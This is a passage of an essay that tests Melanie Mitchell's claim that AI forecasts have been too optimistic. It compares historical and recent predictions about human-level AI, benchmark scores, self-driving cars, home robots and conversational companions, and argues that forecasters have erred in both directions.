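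The post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mainly concern exact, fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. This is a little unfair to the Ingenia Theorem, which also covers methods that use chance and succeed only slightly. But the theorem does concern methods that have to work for all distributions, however large n becomes.

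The proof would also cover only systems that learn from samples of human behaviour, so it would exclude those that learn from self-play, as AlphaGo's successors did, or from automatic checks on proofs and code. Such a system can become better than people at a task without becoming more like them, and a forecast of when machines will be able to do most jobs depends only on how well they do the work.

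## Whether forecasts of AI have in fact been too optimistic

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that there is now a shortage of radiologists, even though AI systems beat doctors on benchmarks for reading scans. A radiologist's job is much more open-ended than a benchmark, and she thinks it is almost a fallacy to assume that a system that can do a set of tasks can also do the job that includes them.

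Hinton was roughly right about test scores and wrong about employment, so whether he was too optimistic depends on which forecast we grade. Likewise, to test Mitchell's premise that AI forecasts have generally been too optimistic, we have to look separately at forecasts of benchmark scores, usable products, and human-level AI.

### Dates for human-level AI before 2021

Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, searched the literature back to the 1950s and collected 257 predictions about AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found that 95 of them gave a timeline for a machine that thinks about as well as a person. They assigned each timeline a single "median AI" date, which takes some judgment when the prediction is as vague as Minsky's "within a generation".

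They then tested two popular beliefs about AI forecasters. The data didn't support the belief that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. The belief that people always predict AI is 15 to 25 years away was supported, since dates in that range were the most common. On The Jim Rutt Show, Mitchell repeated a similar claim, which she credited to Steven Pinker, that AI is always 10 to 20 years away and always will be.

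Always predicting human-level AI in twenty years is bad forecasting, but it isn't always too optimistic. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2035, and that every ten years from 1955 someone predicted it would arrive exactly 20 years later. The six forecasts from 1955 to 2005 give dates that are too early, the 2015 forecast is right, and the 2025 forecast is ten years too late. We can't tell from the earlier failures whether the latest forecast is too early, right or too late.

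A deeper problem with counting failures is that, until human-level AI exists, a forecast of its arrival date can fail only by being too early. Imagine that 100 people in 1970 each chose a different year from 1980 to 2079, and that the true date is 2030. Their average forecast, 2029.5, would be almost exactly right. But an observer in late 2026 would count 46 failed forecasts, all too early, and might conclude that the whole group was far too optimistic.

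The database also gives a lot of weight to people who chose to publish a date. In the early 1970s, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled computer scientists about when machines would reach adult human intelligence. He surveyed roughly ten times as many people as had made the well-known public predictions before 1980, and most of his respondents were right not to expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala appear to have counted the whole survey as a single prediction.

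Muehlhauser (2016) studied what we should learn from this history for the Open Philanthropy Project, which was deciding how much to spend on the risks of advanced AI. He had encountered the view that people have repeatedly over-hyped AI and that we should therefore discount present forecasts. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and about 1973, and that even then it was less common than the best-known quotations suggest. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see in the medium term. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about selling expert systems.

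Mitchell's history of AI springs and winters covers two cycles of funding and disappointment, but only in the first did prominent researchers publicly promise a machine that could do whatever people do. This weakens the history as evidence about human-level AI, because one such episode is a poor basis for a general law about forecasters.

### Whether experts did any better

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that expert and non-expert predictions were indistinguishable, an often-repeated finding that rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each person reached the prediction, in which one possible entry was "expert authority". That label applied to 62 predictions, exactly the number of experts they reported. Several people, including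 Hans Moravec and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups because they gave reasons on one occasion and relied on intuition on another.

Both authors agreed that this was an error. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them, and Grace published the result:

| | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
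| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data are very sparse. Still, researchers trying to build general intelligence were twice as likely as other AI researchers to say it was 10 to 25 years away. This is probably because people who expect AGI soon are more inclined to work on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* accepts that there is probably some bias toward early dates. It attributes the bias to selection, because optimists become experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

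Selection alone could make published forecasts too early, even if forecasters don't misunderstand intelligence. Suppose everyone guesses honestly, half of them too early and half too late, and those who guess too early are three times as likely to publish. Three-quarters of the published forecasts will then be too early. Mitchell's explanation could also be true, but we can't tell from the published dates alone how much of the bias it accounts for.

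### Benchmark scores since 2021

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to grade because they come due within a few years and can miss in either direction. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, ran a tournament on AI progress that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, with questions about outcomes six months to more than six years ahead. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions with known answers found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. So when Mitchell posted her essay, forecasts of this kind may have been slightly too optimistic, as she said.

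In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, arranged a contest in which paid forecasters predicted AI scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then got 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, but a Google model reached 50.3 percent, an improvement more than seven times as large as they had predicted. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1 percent and the best model got 67.5. But progress was slower than they expected on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering. Mitchell's essay mentions vulnerability to such tampering as one of deep learning's flaws.

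The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a larger tournament in 2022. It included AI specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists' median answer was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. Experimental systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' general skill did not help here, perhaps because they rely heavily on how often similar things have happened before, and this had no close precedent.

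According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts.

At least one forecast since then has been too optimistic rather than too cautious. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. Early in 2026, they graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the events they had placed at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. The forecast was optimistic only about the pace of progress, since Kokotajlo and his colleagues dreaded much of what they predicted.

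These contests don't show that benchmark forecasters have a fixed bias. In the 2021 and 2022 contests, forecasters underestimated how quickly language models would improve at mathematics. *AI 2027*, written after everybody had seen that improvement, predicted faster progress than occurred.

### Laundry before code

A survey from 2016 gives a clearer view of where forecasters' intuitions went wrong. AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do each of a list of tasks. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares some of their answers with what had happened by 2023:

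| Task | Forecast | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players of Angry Birds | 2020 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice | 2021 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | mid-2021 | Not by 2023 |
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 |
| Learn to sort much longer lists than it was trained on | 2021 | 2022 |
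| Write Python code for algorithms such as quicksort | 2026 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite correct answer | 2026 | 2022 |

The researchers were too optimistic about some tasks and too pessimistic about others, so their average error might make their forecasts look reasonably good. For example, they expected machines to fold laundry about five years before machines could program a standard sorting method, but the programming came first.

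Most adults can fold a shirt, but few can write quicksort, so ranking tasks by how hard they are for people would put laundry first, as these researchers did. This looks like a real case of Mitchell's second fallacy among experts, nearly thirty years after Moravec published his book. It led them to forecast laundry too early and code too late.

The other tasks fit this explanation less well. Angry Birds is a video game in which the player launches birds at buildings, and a machine can play it without hands. Perhaps machines had not beaten its best players because no large company had put much effort into it. Machines managed the sorting task and the factual questions only a year later than forecast, which is close enough to count those forecasts as successes.

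### Cars, housekeepers and companions

In her abstract, Mitchell says that self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions had proved much harder to build than many people expected. Five years later, some of these have succeeded much more than others.

Self-driving cars arrived later and in smaller numbers than headlines had promised. A 2016 *Business Insider* headline predicted 10 million of them by 2020. Mitchell was right that such promises had failed, although Waymo did open a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. At the end of 2025, Waymo had about 2,500 cars, one for every 4,000 in the headline. Other companies also had driverless vehicles, but far too few to close the gap. Narayanan, in his January 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, describes driverless cars and trucks as already on the road and much safer than human drivers.

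Carmakers had usually promised a car that customers could own and that would drive them anywhere while they slept or read. Nobody was selling one at the end of 2025. Driverless taxis work within areas that their operators have chosen and mapped, and staff in remote centres send guidance when a car cannot handle a situation on its own.

Rodney Brooks has kept a public scorecard on such promises since January 2018, and updates it every year. It lists the dates that car companies had announced for driverless cars, and one after another has passed without the product. He also grades his own forecasts, which were much more cautious. One was that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024. Brooks was right that the companies were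 too optimistic, but he seems to have overcorrected. He can object that Waymo relies on remote staff and limits where its cars will stop, but his forecast still looks to me about eight years too pessimistic.

Housekeeping robots best support Mitchell's argument. Robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale for over twenty years, but a housekeeper also has to clear tables, wash up and put clothes away. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid robot for the home, at $20,000. Customers had to accept that a company employee might control the robot remotely for chores it hadn't learned, seeing their home through its cameras. Neo is progress, but a robot that sometimes needs a human operator falls well short of what people had in mind. Brooks doesn't expect an affordable robot before 2035 that can even get around almost any American home.

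Conversational companions arrived soon after Mitchell listed them as a disappointment. By the end of 2022, language models could hold a conversation with anyone, and by 2023 millions of people were using apps that offered an artificial friend or partner. This doesn't show that such programs are good company or good for their users. But conversation was one of Mitchell's main examples of something people do without much thought and that is hardest for machines, so this mistake matters more to her argument than an error only about timing would.

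She also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, who said in 2015 that Facebook aimed to get better than human level at vision, hearing, language and general cognition within five to ten years. By the end of that period, in 2025, AI systems had beaten people on many tests of the first three, but general cognition was still in dispute. However, Zuckerberg called this a goal, and a company may announce a goal it thinks unlikely in order to attract staff and investors.

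### Human-level AI since 2021

Surveys of AI researchers can show how forecasts of human-level AI have changed, but not yet whether they were right. In 2022, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In 2023, according to Sarma and colleagues, that date was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour shifted even more, from 2164 to 2116.

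Thirteen years is a very large revision for a single year. The most obvious cause is ChatGPT, which came out between the two surveys. Sarma and colleagues note that the wording of a survey question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the whole revision. The main question stayed the same, so wording doesn't explain the change, but answers this sensitive to wording are unlikely to reflect careful calculation. Forecasts on Metaculus and from models based on computing power have also moved earlier, with central estimates in the 2030s.

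The revision doesn't prove that the earlier forecasts were too pessimistic, because the respondents may have overreacted to one impressive product. Forecasters' moods do swing. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) gives the example of the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who said in October 2025 that AI agents were "slop" and would take another decade to work. Two months later he tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". The agents had improved in those two months, but not by ten years' worth of ordinary progress. His first forecast was probably too late, and his reaction may have been too strong.

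Shane Legg made one of the few serious AI forecasts whose predicted date has arrived. In 2008 he predicted human-level AI in the mid-2020s. A few years later he expressed his forecast as a log-normal distribution, with 2025 as the most likely year. Its mean was later, in 2028, because the distribution has a long tail of late dates.

Whether Legg was right depends on how human-level AI is defined. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) answers yes, which would make his date about right. Legg seems to have a higher standard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that he co-wrote, treats human-level AGI as still to come, "perhaps within the next decade or less", but adds that it could take longer and that AI progress is notoriously difficult to predict.

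By that stricter standard, Legg's 2008 forecast was too optimistic, but the size of the error matters. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, Legg will have predicted 17 years for something that took 22, which is a good forecast over such a long period. Simon predicted in 1960 that it would take 20 years, and it will have taken 70. If it arrives in 2070, Legg will have been off by 45 years, and his forecast, like Simon's, will have been far too optimistic.

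### Mitchell's century

Mitchell's essay gave no date for human-level intelligence, but in December 2019, sixteen months earlier, she told the podcast host Lex Fridman that creating it would take "more than 100 years". She expected existing methods to keep improving at narrow tasks, but thought they had fundamental limits and that we would first have to understand our own minds to a significant extent. She said more than once that she might be wrong. She had already been surprised by how much large networks and large amounts of data could achieve, given that they had nothing to do with how our minds work.

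If she still held this view in 2021, her forecast was 2120 or later, at least 60 years after the medians of the surveys she cited, which fell between 2040 and 2060. A reader who knew this would take the title of the essay more literally. The view also made her a forecaster, and her forecast can fail as others have. It can't be judged too pessimistic until human-level AI arrives, just as nobody could fault the forecast of 2090.

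Her statements in 2026 suggest that AI has progressed faster than she expected. When Quanta Magazine asked what had surprised her most, she said it was how far AI had come through training on huge amounts of human language and images, and that she "never would've dreamed it". In March she told Riley that the speed of progress had surprised her. She gave no new date in either interview. She still doubts that AI's success in mathematics will carry over to other fields, and compares it to Deep Blue's victory, which led to little progress elsewhere. She doesn't think the average person would have to fear for their job even if AI solved every problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind.

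The host, Steven Strogatz, reminded her that about five years earlier she had told him machines could not transfer their brilliance beyond the domain they were trained on. She replied that she had been talking about a program that played an Atari game, and that a language model has been trained on so much that she no longer knows what would count as transfer. This is a reasonable answer, since we can't test whether a system can handle new material without knowing what it has already seen. But without it, her earlier claim would count against her, because in 2021 few people would have described proving theorems, writing code and discussing a novel as the same domain.

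Douglas Hofstadter, Mitchell's doctoral adviser, has revised his view more dramatically. When he began working on AI in the 1970s, human-level machines seemed so remote that he saw no danger in trying to build them. The mathematician Jack Schwartz had said they were a hundred Nobel prizes away, an estimate Mitchell later repeated. In 2014 Hofstadter told a meeting at Google that he was "terrified" that a program might use shallow methods to compose beautiful music, which he places at the core of being human.

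Douglas Hofstadter still thought little of language models in June 2022, when he wrote in *The Economist* about nonsense questions that had fooled GPT-3. Asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, it had given a date. About a year later, he told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, because computers were doing things he had thought far beyond them. He thought AI might soon far surpass people.

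If misunderstanding intelligence makes people expect too much of AI, as Mitchell argues, those who appreciate its complexity should forecast better. Few people have spent longer than Hofstadter and Mitchell on how complicated ordinary thought is, yet both were astonished by how much language models could do. Their understanding of the mind did not give them an advantage in predicting the main surprise of the past five years. They are only two people, though, and they might still turn out to be right about human-level AI. Hofstadter's fear that AI will overtake us is not evidence that it will, and he went on criticising the prose that these models write.

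### What errors in both directions show

The forecasts made in 1960 and by carmakers in 2016 might suggest that AI always takes longer than people expect, but developments since 2022 might suggest the opposite. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities "often emerge faster than experts expect". Good examples support both generalisations, but neither would have reliably predicted progress in all of cars, conversation and laundry.

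Mitchell could reply that benchmark scores measure narrow abilities, where she agrees that AI keeps advancing. This is a good reply, so Steinhardt's contest does not refute the first fallacy. But she can't make the same reply about conversation, because she had offered it as an example of a hard, general ability.

Errors in both directions are also consistent with the second fallacy, which is to judge how hard a task is for machines by how hard it is for humans. People who do this should be too optimistic about laundry and too pessimistic about code, as they were in 2016. These errors make forecasts too optimistic overall only when the forecast is about a machine that needs every ability, because such a machine can't be built until the last ability is achieved. A forecast of when machines will do most office work may not depend on progress in robotics, and the error about code could make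 the predicted date too late.

Intuitions about intelligence may still be a poor guide to when machines will acquire an ability, making some forecasts too early and others too late. But a mix of early and late forecasts is weak evidence even for this weaker claim, because forecasters of any difficult subject make both kinds of error. To attribute the errors to intuitions about intelligence, we need to show that they follow the pattern those intuitions would produce. The 2016 survey provides a little evidence of this. A better study would cover many more tasks, have one group rate how hard each is for people and another forecast when machines will do it, and then check whether the ratings predict the errors.

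The weaker claim, that our intuitions about the difficulty of AI are unreliable, also applies to sceptics. Mitchell argues that AI is harder than we think, but if our intuitions err in both directions, some of it will be easier than we think.

Narayanan draws a different lesson from the poor record of AI researchers' predictions. He thinks we should worry less about forecasting capabilities and more about adapting to technology we already know is coming. New inventions take a long time to spread, he argues, so societies have time to react after a breakthrough. Factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity. Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and governments could have spent that time working out how to compensate drivers who would lose their jobs. Instead, he says, people are only now paying attention to driverless cars and pushing to ban them.

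His advice is sensible for cars, which companies have to build and regulators have to approve city by city, but it is less reassuring about software. ChatGPT gained many millions of users within about two months of its release, and schools had to decide in the middle of a term how to handle homework.

Adapting early also requires a forecast. Officials who want to compensate taxi drivers before they lose their jobs have to estimate when that will happen, and a government that had prepared for 10 million driverless cars by 2020 would have wasted a lot of money. Narayanan writes that there was little reason to doubt that self-driving cars would one day be viable, but plenty of people did doubt it in 2021, after a decade of broken promises.
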